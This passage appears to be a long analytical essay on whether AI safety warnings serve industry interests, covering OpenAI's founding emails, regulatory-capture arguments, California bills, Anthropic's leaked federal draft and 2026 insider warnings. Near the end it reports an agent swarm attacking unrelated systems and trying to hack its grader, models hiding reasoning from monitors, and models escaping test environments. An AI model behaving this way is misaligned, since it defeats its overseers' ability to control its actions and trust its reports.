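The founders' fear of Google seems genuine. In February 2016 Musk wrote to a colleague that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The email was private, so he wasn't trying to impress the public, though he was urging his colleague to spend more on recruiting. He worried mainly about who would control the technology, which is a different danger from extinction. Greg Brockman, another founder, mentioned extinction in 2018 when he wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone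 dies."

In private messages, OpenAI's founders discussed being less open than the company's name suggested. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, wrote in January 2016 that it would be "totally OK to not share the science" as powerful AI came closer, although sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk answered, "Yup". The exchange looks less like deceit when read with a draft Brockman wrote two months later for a fact-checker at Wired. In it he said much the same about withholding dangerous work, but left out the part about recruitment.

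The founders fell out in 2017, when they decided that they needed far more money and discussed setting up a company. Musk wanted to "unequivocally have initial control", but said this would change quickly. He imagined having a quarter of the influence on a board, which would have perhaps sixteen members if it really ended up "deciding the fate of the world". According to notes that Musk's associate Shivon Zilis made in August, Brockman and Sutskever's only non-negotiable demand was a firm agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people).

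On September 20 Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He reminded Musk that they had founded OpenAI to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that Musk feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one. He wrote that it was therefore "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator". Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job.

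Sutskever and Brockman were almost as critical of Altman. They didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and complained that his reasons kept changing. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" they asked. They also admitted that they had let the thought of financial returns drive their own decisions and had been too afraid to speak up earlier. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough. He left the board the following February, after arguing that OpenAI should join forces with Tesla, his car company.

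The emails show that the founders feared someone would use AI to seize power, and that this fear gave them a reason to seek a great deal of power themselves, along with some money. They don't support the claim that the founders invented a danger to get rich. The founders were the people best placed to judge one another's motives, and they couldn't do it. Sutskever therefore stopped relying on Musk's intentions and refused him a position in which they would matter.

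The 2026 trial mostly added detail to what was already known. The Verge reported from the exhibits that Musk had largely drafted OpenAI's mission and stressed the importance of a non-profit, and that Brockman and Sutskever had worried about how much control he had. Court papers made public that January also quoted Brockman's 2017 diary, in which he wondered what would get him to a billion dollars. OpenAI said that Musk's side had quoted the diary selectively.

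Musk has a competing interest, because he founded a rival company, xAI, in 2023. The Associated Press' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes Altman dismissing the lawsuit: "He's a competitor and we're doing well." Competition may explain why Musk sued, but it doesn't explain what Sutskever wrote seven years earlier. Sutskever's doubts about Altman lasted longer than his doubts about Musk. In November 2023, he and other board members dismissed Altman, who was back in charge within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave.

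### Power without bad motives

Sutskever had objected to the structure without claiming to know what Musk would do with it. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, applied similar reasoning to the whole movement in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power. He added that this does not make its members selfish and that their strategies may even be right. But outsiders can't easily tell good motives from bad ones when both lead to the same behaviour.

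Ngo's examples include raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, trying to shape the values of AI systems, and giving jobs and grants to people who already share the worry. Some groups also recruit students, including those still at school. All campaigners do some of this, but Ngo thinks AI safety does more of it than most, because its members judge actions by their results and power helps achieve almost any result. They also feel that time is short and that nobody else will act. And they have concentrated on a small elite with similar motives, whereas environmentalists, for example, built a broad movement.

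Ngo expected the world to push back, because people have learned to distrust anyone who gathers power, whatever reasons they give. He already saw signs of this in attacks on billionaire donors and in conspiratorial journalism. Critics were also asking whose values AI would follow, and a rival movement had formed to defend open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He predicted that these struggles would get harder as more people realised the value of controlling AI, since some of the newcomers would be very good at winning them. He advised informing the public, helping to prevent anyone from concentrating power, and caring more about whether officials are competent than whether they are already worried about AI. He later warned against believing that it is one's job to "ensure" that things go well, because other people then become obstacles to control. The Singularity Institute's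 2011 strategic plan had said that the institute existed "to ensure" that advanced machine intelligence benefits society.

Readers quickly pointed out that Ngo worked at OpenAI. The company was trying to acquire more power than any campaign group, and it would gain if campaigners became reluctant to ask for laws. Ngo hadn't mentioned his job in the first version and added it after they complained. They were right to want it disclosed, but his list of examples is public, so anyone can check it without trusting him. He also agreed that AI companies seek power, and said he had left them out because everyone already knew this.

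The comparison with other movements is the weakest part of Ngo's case. He didn't measure anything, and one reader asked whether AI safety was really hungrier for power than the Fabian Society or the Sierra Club. Environmentalists who want to reorganise the whole economy also seek a lot of power. At most, his three features make the claim plausible for a young movement with rich donors and few members.

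Other readers objected that asking a government to act is different from taking power oneself. A woman who asks the council to put a traffic warden outside a school doesn't gain any power over drivers, but they may think she has if she also writes the job description, trains the candidates and helps appoint a friend. Ngo thought most proposals for AI safety regulation resembled the second case, because they would let people from the community judge which AI models companies could release. His argument has some force against a licensing scheme that relies on the movement's own experts. The halt MIRI proposes would give its staff much less power than its original plan, but it would give governments a great deal.

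The community is also made up of separate groups, including university professors, small charities that quarrel with their funders, and employees of the companies that other members want to shut down. Ngo answered that such differences always look larger from inside, as those between Baptists and Episcopalians do to members of the two churches. Outsiders may well lump the groups together, so one group's behaviour can damage the reputation of the rest. But that doesn't make a professor who has never asked for a grant responsible for what a foundation does in Washington.

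Some of the hostility Ngo predicted has appeared, including David Sacks's attack on Anthropic and Thiel's lectures. This supports his theory less than it seems to, because companies and investors who stood to lose from regulation would have fought it however politely advocates behaved. A later review on the page of Ngo's essay scored the essay zero for this reason. The reviewer didn't dispute Ngo's facts, but thought that American politics turns any prominent issue into a party quarrel and that a more cooperative tone would not have prevented it.

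Ngo took up the party quarrel in a talk in Boston, which he published the following March, after leaving OpenAI. Ngo (2025), in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, warned that a movement with good intentions can do enormous damage once it has real influence. He accused environmentalists of making climate change worse by blocking nuclear power, and told his audience to believe about 80 per cent of this. He thought AI safety could fail in a similar way, for instance by centralising control over AI and so making it easier for a person or an AI to seize that control.

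In the talk, Ngo divided people who worry about AI into two camps. One fears anarchy, in which any small group could use AI to make a biological weapon, and wants central control. The other fears that a few officials, companies or machines will end up with all the power, and wants AI to be as widely available as possible. Each camp's solution is close to what the other fears. Ngo admitted that he leaned towards the second camp and had no great solution, but he pointed to the American constitution as an attempt to prevent both tyranny and disorder. He wanted rules for AI with checks strong enough for both sides to trust, not just an agency with a veto. He said advocates should think of themselves as first responders, who are badly needed but would make a mess of things if they tried to do the whole job.

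Such checks would be hard to apply to MIRI's proposed halt. The halt is supposed to last until humanity's understanding of AI has "drastically changed", so somebody would need the authority to decide when that had happened. MIRI concedes that regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to go on.

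## The 2023 extinction statement and the charge of regulatory capture

The halt to advanced AI research that MIRI wants would hurt every AI company. Milder rules could help some companies by keeping competitors out, and in 2023 critics began to suspect that the industry's leaders were warning of extinction to get such rules.

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability or date and proposes no policy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it.

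Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two professors whose work underlies modern AI, head the list of signatories. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic come next. Other signatories include Bill Gates, a congressman, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, a former head of disarmament at the United Nations, and researchers at universities and institutes in China and Russia. The organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, notes that executives from Microsoft and Google signed but Meta's did not. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* says the organisers verified every signature by email or personal contact.

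The list does fairly well on the comparison test, since McKibben and the disarmament official had nothing obvious to gain from rules that favoured OpenAI. But about twenty of the first fifty signatories worked for companies that build AI. They gave up nothing by signing, and some might profit from what governments did next.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The investor Marc Andreessen replied a week later with a 7,000-word essay, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He told a podcast that he had written it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). The essay divided the people who wanted new rules into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", after two groups that gained from the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. The Baptists believed that drink was ruining society, and the bootleggers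 made fortunes by selling it illegally.

Andreessen's Baptists sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect a cartel of approved AI companies from start-ups and open-source software. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was supposed to limit the power of the big American banks. The banks grew after it passed, but he doesn't show that the Act caused their growth.

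Andreessen then takes back part of his concession to the Baptists. Anyone who receives a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic", he writes, is probably a bootlegger as well. By that rule, cancer researchers would also be bootleggers, because they are paid to study the danger they warn about. Alan Jacobs, in his notes on the essay, followed one of the links offered as evidence and found a Stanford project on the benefits and dangers of AI, by researchers who already worked at the university.

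Andreessen also says that attacking people's motives isn't enough, and he addresses the danger itself. He claims that AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and that nobody has said what would prove the warnings false. Jacobs gives a partial answer by pointing out that Andreessen's essay first describes AI as "infinitely compassionate", then a few pages later as only code, no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

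The theory is older than the AI debate. In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle went to work for a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, hoping to teach regulators some economics. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalls being surprised that industry representatives didn't always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would get rid of them. His example was Sunday closing laws, which Baptists lobbied for on moral grounds and bootleggers liked because they closed the legal competition for a day.

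In a later article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argues that lasting regulation of this kind needs both groups. The Baptists supply the moral case and the bootleggers help pay for the politics. He adds that bootleggers can be recognized by the details they want in a law, which matter to them more than its principle, so they would never support a ban on *drinking* on Sundays. They like rules that are stricter for new firms than for existing ones, exemptions for whatever already exists, and requirements to use a technology they already own.

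His best case is the American Clean Air Act of 1977, which made every new coal-fired power station install costly scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did the producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, who no longer had to fear competition from cleaner western coal. He also describes how the timber company Weyerhaeuser hired biologists to look for spotted owls on land it didn't own. Logging restrictions to protect the owls covered 320,000 acres of the company's own land and more than five million acres of federal forest. Timber prices rose sharply, and the company's quarterly profit rose 81 per cent. But the owls were real, and the theory doesn't imply that the Baptists are wrong about the harm.

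Yandle remarks that once people know the theory, they see bootleggers and Baptists everywhere. That wide reach is also a weakness, because almost every law benefits somebody. The theory is a useful test of AI regulation only if some facts could count against it. If the charge of capture is right, the large AI companies should support the rules, the rules should burden newcomers most, and the newcomers should be the ones complaining.

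When Andreessen wrote, his one good piece of evidence was Altman's Senate testimony of May 16, 2023, that the government should license the most powerful AI models. Licensing would have suited OpenAI, which already had such a model. But the journalist Billy Perrigo soon obtained European Commission documents showing that OpenAI had privately lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, so he had either changed his mind about licensing or never wanted it much.

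### Two Californian bills

California's SB 1047, proposed by State Senator Scott Wiener in 2024, was a better test of the theory. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who didn't comply. The bill covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train, and expensive modifications of them. Hardly any start-up had that much to spend on one model.

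The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that Andreessen co-founded, opposed it. So did OpenAI and Google, where Altman and Hassabis worked, although both men had signed the statement on extinction a year earlier and this was the most prominent bill to act on it.

The companies that would have made up the cartel tried to kill the law that was supposed to create it, which is close to the opposite of what Andreessen predicted. A company could still be suspected of enjoying the reputation it gets from a solemn warning while refusing to pay for the remedy, but that would be an accusation of empty talk, which is different from capture.

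The charge of regulatory capture fit Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, more closely. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for testing the safety of AI, and critics pointed out that a law requiring audits could bring it customers. He gave up his shares in July 2024 and invited investors on the other side of the debate to do the same.

Anthropic first asked for large changes to SB 1047, including an end to most enforcement before any harm had occurred. After Wiener accepted some of them, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In December 2026 Amodei gave his account in a long post, which the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 described in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He wrote that every large company hated the bill, and that he expected a veto unless at least one of them was neutral. He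 said he therefore sketched several alternative versions, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and telephoned the governor.

So Anthropic weakened the bill and made it more likely to pass. If Amodei's account is accurate, he wanted a law that his competitors didn't want. Newsom vetoed the bill anyway in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which left out small developers, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. A bill written to protect large companies from competition would have burdened small developers.

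Wiener introduced a milder bill, SB 53, in 2025, and Newsom signed it that September. It requires large developers to publish their plans for avoiding catastrophes and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Most of the requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before it became law. OpenAI asked Newsom to count companies as compliant if they already followed European or federal rules, and Andreessen Horowitz kept campaigning against state AI laws.

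The revenue threshold is hard to reconcile with a plot against start-ups, but a company just above it could still suffer. Suppose that compliance costs every covered company $5 million a year, an invented figure. For a company with revenue of $500 million that is

5 ÷ 500 = 1 per cent

For one with revenue of $20 billion it is

5 ÷ 20,000 = 0.025 per cent

Relative to its size, the larger company bears a fortieth of the burden that the smaller one does. But a company with revenue of $499 million bears almost none, and anyone who hopes to compete with the leading companies must spend far more than $5 million on computers.

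Anthropic's endorsement fits the theory better in another respect, because Anthropic said SB 53 would formalise practices that it and several other companies already followed. Yandle's bootleggers like rules that require a technology they already use, and a company that already writes safety reports loses little when its rivals have to write them too. It might even gain, if its rivals had been saving money by skipping them. But a company that sincerely believed in safety reports would also write them and want others to.

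### Sacks and Anthropic

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture at the expense of start-ups. He was replying to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described his fear of what AI was becoming.

Amodei answered on October 21, 2025, by pointing to the revenue threshold in SB 53, which Anthropic had supported partly because it spared start-ups. He said harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them bought Anthropic's products. He added that the company preferred one federal standard to differing state laws but had opposed a plan to ban state laws for ten years with nothing to replace them.

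The answer works well against the charge as Sacks put it, but it is incomplete. A bootlegger would worry about other developers of large models, especially those that give their models away, rather than start-ups that buy Anthropic's models. Anthropic has also pressed for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, where many of the best free models come from. Amodei defends the controls on national security grounds, but they would hold back some of his competitors whether or not he is sincere.

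### The bill that leaked

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main provisions. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could act. Companies could pay the evaluators who checked their models, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

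The angriest critics were safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. FRONTIER sets standards for evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also require the court to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, but not the harm of leaving the model alone. Hashim thought the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. He also praised parts of the draft, such as its rules on company security.

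The draft would override state laws like SB 53, and it was written to prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. This fits Yandle's account, in which companies with a national market prefer a uniform federal statute to local judges, who are unpredictable and sometimes shut polluters down.

But nearly the whole industry, including companies that oppose Anthropic on everything else, wants federal law to override state law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The draft also added a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because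 it overrode so much state law.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft translated the company's published proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices. He promised to revise the wording on state laws. He also argued that the power to block models was substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. This didn't satisfy the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought the draft looked as if Anthropic was putting its business first. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he takes the danger of abuse seriously but argues that some AI accidents can't be undone, so the government must be able to stop a model first and debate it afterwards.

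The draft is the strongest evidence of regulatory capture in this dispute. It doesn't support Andreessen's version of the charge, because it would have protected OpenAI and Google from the government as much as Anthropic, and its critics didn't say it would shut out newcomers. Hashim thinks Anthropic was protecting itself from an executive branch that had already singled it out. In Yandle's theory, "Baptists", who support a law on moral grounds, and "bootleggers", who profit from it, want the same law, but here the moral campaigners read the company's draft and denounced it.

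In his December post, Amodei said that the text wasn't even a first draft of a real bill and that he was responsible for its mistakes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported that he admitted he hadn't read it. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) lists what he promised to support, including compulsory testing, evaluators with the same access as employees, and waiting periods to slow down AI that improves itself. He said federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could add to. The promise conflicts with the October text, and anyone can check it against the next bill the company supports.

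The post also revived the question of standing. 华尔街见闻 quotes a user who asked why the head of a private company was drafting American law and concluded that Amodei wanted control over who may build AI. Amodei had written that Anthropic was promoting bills stronger than SB 53 in five other states and had played a key part in passing one in Illinois. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes him as asking the government to impose his own rules on all his competitors. Companies and charities often draft bills, and legislators can rewrite them. But the public can object only to drafts it has seen, and it saw this one only because of a leak.

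### Money on both sides

Critics have also questioned the safety movement's funding. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying more than a dozen AI policy fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy. The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and one of the foundation's leaders was married to Anthropic's president. Politico's sources worried that the fellows would steer Congress towards focusing on extinction risk and adopting licensing rules that favoured the largest companies.

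Horizon denied telling its fellows what to think, and the report didn't identify any law the fellows had changed. But advisers can be useful to a donor without taking orders, because a foundation that pays only people who already share its worries can fill an office with honest advisers who all give the same advice.

Two months later Politico found a similar arrangement on the other side. A scientific association had placed six AI fellows in Senate offices with money from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Companies also lobby directly, and since 2025 both camps have funded political action committees, which spend money on elections. The table gives some of the larger published sums.

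| Who paid, and for what | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, federal lobbying on all subjects | 2024 | $24.4 million |
| OpenAI, federal lobbying | 2024 | $1.76 million |
| Anthropic, federal lobbying | 2024 | $0.72 million |
| Donors to Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state laws | 2025 | $125 million |
| Anthropic, to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards | February 2026 | $20 million |
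| Meta, for its own political committees | by February 2026 | $65 million |

Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were among the main donors to Leading the Future. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety law much like California's. Amodei has said that Anthropic funded political work to counter the group.

If large AI companies wanted strict rules to protect them from competition, they probably wouldn't spend most of their political money on candidates who oppose those rules. This is strong evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but weaker evidence about Anthropic, which funded the other side and might be a bootlegger on its own, supporting regulation because it would profit from it. The table also leaves out philanthropic spending on AI safety, which titotal put at about half a billion dollars in 2024.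 Most of that went to research and training, but some of the people it trained now advise governments.

### Andreessen's own interests

Andreessen defines a bootlegger as someone who stands to profit from the policy they recommend, a description that also fits him. TIME reports that his firm invested in 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. In March 2023, three months before the essay, it led a $150 million investment in Character.AI, which sells conversations with artificial characters. In the essay, he promised that people would have AI friends and that every child would have an AI tutor with "infinite love".

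Andreessen's firm has since backed both developers of large models and companies that build on free ones. It would gain from light regulation and a steady supply of free models, and he argues for both. His interests all match his opinions, whereas the signatories who ran AI companies at least had interests on both sides, since a frightened government might shut those companies down.

The timing test counts slightly in his favor, because he was praising software in 2011, well before the current AI boom, though he was already an investor then. Sacks also came to the White House from venture capital. Their financial interests don't make the two men wrong about SB 1047, which many academics with no investments also opposed. But they can't disqualify their opponents for having a financial interest without disqualifying themselves.

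### Does extinction crowd out other harms?

Many critics on the left dislike Andreessen's politics but share his suspicion that talk of extinction serves AI companies. They say it distracts from what AI does now. A June 2023 *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about a future doomsday when AI poses risks today, and Natasha Lennard made much the same complaint in 2026.

The critics' argument assumes that attention is scarce. If newspapers and legislators spend time on a machine that might kill everyone, they have less for software that wrongly turns down a tenant or helps the police arrest the wrong man. That would suit the companies, because the tenant can sue, unlike the victims of a future catastrophe. The extinction story also makes the builders of AI look like the only people who understand the technology.

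Hendrycks anticipated this criticism in the Center for AI Safety's press release, where he said that governments should deal with malicious use and misinformation as well as the threat to human existence. Attention may also be less limited than the critics suppose. Someone who becomes worried about AI for one reason may start reading about the others, and an inspector with access to a company to check for one danger can also check for another.

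In a study published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how news headlines about AI affect the public's worries. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and others read about its benefits. People who read the catastrophic headlines became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

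This is good evidence against the claim that frightening headlines make ordinary readers forget about bias. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, since each participant saw only a few. A survey also lets people say they are very worried about everything, because it doesn't make them choose. Asking participants to divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of harm would have been a harder test.

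Legislators face something like that test every week. Suppose a committee can hold twenty hearings on AI in a year and gives five to extinction. Only fifteen remain for everything else, even if every member is as worried about biased software as before. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't show whether this happens, because they measured worry among the public, and a committee could be distracted even if the public isn't.

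Legislators' actions offer some crude evidence about whether the warnings drew attention away from present harms. In the autumn of 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, the US Senate held nine private forums on AI. One was about doomsday scenarios, and others covered work, elections, privacy and copyright. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed seventeen other AI bills, several of them about faked images and voices. Nobody knows how many forums or laws there would have been without the warnings, but present harms were plainly still on the agenda.

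Bareis and Ackerl have studied how the extinction narrative entered European politics. The clearest sign of its arrival came in September 2023, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the Center for AI Safety's sentence in her annual speech to the European Parliament. This was a triumph for advocates, but to critics it showed how quickly a government could adopt the language of a Californian charity from outside its electorate.

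European legislators don't seem to have been distracted from present uses of AI when they passed the AI Act the following year. The Commission had proposed the Act in 2021 to regulate those uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, and those rules survived. Legislators added duties for the developers of very large models, including a duty to assess "systemic risks". In November 2025, when the duties for large models were already in force, the Commission proposed postponing the rules on hiring and similar uses. Someone could cite that as an example of distraction, but the Commission said the necessary technical standards weren't ready, and Airbus, Mistral and other European companies had been asking for a delay because they found the rules complicated and expensive.

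## The September 2026 warnings from inside Anthropic

Chief executives and investors did most of the arguing over regulation, but a researcher started the next dispute. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

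### From a resignation to a share sale

Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He thought researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also questioned the companies' standing, because he thought private companies shouldn't make this decision alone. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems to their makers' intentions, replied the next day, "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger believed the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence to its makers' intentions.

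On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

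He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. None of these steps involved stopping model training. Two days later, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the heads of other large AI companies had joined the call.

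Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to go public. Its prospectus was available by October 2, a filing on October 26 set out who would control the company, and the offering had taken place by late November. On November 24 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, the sources said that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep such models inside the companies or stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and said the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements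 that could slow its releases.

The Axios report is the closest available source to a private record of these months, and it matches the public warnings. But its sources were anonymous and chose to talk to a journalist, and it doesn't show how many of their colleagues disagreed. A model can also be unsafe to release without being able to kill everyone.

### Rival explanations

The timing looked convenient to a suspicious reader, because both companies were heading for a share sale and technology that might end the world sounds valuable to investors. The newsletter writer Ryan Broderick said the industry "wants us to keep talking about AI like this", and the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine has repeatedly described Sam Altman's talk of world-ending technology as a good sales pitch. Stauffer (2026), in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, was struck instead by how closely the warnings coincided with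 a push for new regulations.

Anthropic had already lost some business that summer because its models looked dangerous. In June the Trump administration put export controls on its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access to them. Masnick, who writes for Techdirt, reports that a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, triggered the controls, and that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had tipped off the government. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards. International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026) notes that Anthropic listed clashes with the government as a business risk in its prospectus.

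These facts support Alexander's argument that a plot to sell AI by calling it deadly would be stupid. The warnings could still have raised the share price, since investors may care more about power than about a few weeks of lost sales. The prospectus is not evidence of sincerity, because lawyers list every risk they can think of so that shareholders can't sue later. To test whether the warnings raised the share price, someone would have to compare what investors were prepared to pay before and after each one.

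David Karpf, who studies political communication, rejects the idea that the warnings are only marketing. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) says the insiders "do believe what they are saying", but that their belief is no reason for anyone else to share it. He argues that practically everyone in AI safety belongs to the rationalist community, whose members' careers, fortunes and love lives are all tied to it, and who have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. He credits the computer scientist Cal Newport with observing that rationalism is essentially a cult. Newport made his case in the New York Times on September 5, so he wasn't responding to Coxon.

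Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, reports in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon was a fellow at a London "college of political technology" in 2021, before he had worked on any leading AI model. In 2022 Coxon reportedly received about $20,000 from a scholarship programme for people concerned with the long-term future, though Goertzel concedes the exact figure is now "online gossip". Goertzel thinks Coxon's fear is heartfelt, but that Coxon timed his announcement for effect, with help from an organised movement.

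If Goertzel is right, Coxon passes the timing test, because he was worried before he had a job or shares to protect. But he is also a less useful witness than someone who joined with no fear of the company's product and left terrified, because he might have left terrified whatever he saw. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but that he was worried about what the race would make it do later.

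Others, including Hubinger and Alexander, think the alarm is both sincere and justified, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Their best evidence comes from incidents, so it doesn't depend on anyone's character. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of a testing environment and reached real computer systems without permission. Outsiders also investigated the Hugging Face incident. These incidents show that developers can't always control the systems they already have, but concluding that AI could cause extinction requires a further argument about much stronger systems.

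The journalist Karl Bode doesn't think anyone has made that argument. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026), he calls the prospect of extinction by software "completely unsubstantiated" and says there is no evidence that software is about to become aware. But Coxon's posts were about systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources", and a program needn't be aware to do either. Bode's main complaint, that the press forgot about corruption and deregulation for a week, is valid whether or not the danger is real.

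### Amodei before Anthropic

Alexander's main evidence on timing is a 62-page transcript of a meeting on October 27, 2013, at which Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others discussed MIRI's strategy. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford with no AI company to promote, and OpenAI would not be founded for another two years. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate. The policy adviser he hired that year proposed to executives that a coalition of AI laboratories eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. The adviser later recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to the question of how to raise more money and win.

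This nearly disproves the claim that Amodei invented the danger to promote Anthropic. But Alexander goes too far when he says that company leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that slowing AI down had "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. He has long feared the danger, but he began asking for a slowdown only when Anthropic was already one of the leading companies. He may have been following the evidence, as he says, but a slowdown also suits a company near the front better than one trying to catch up.

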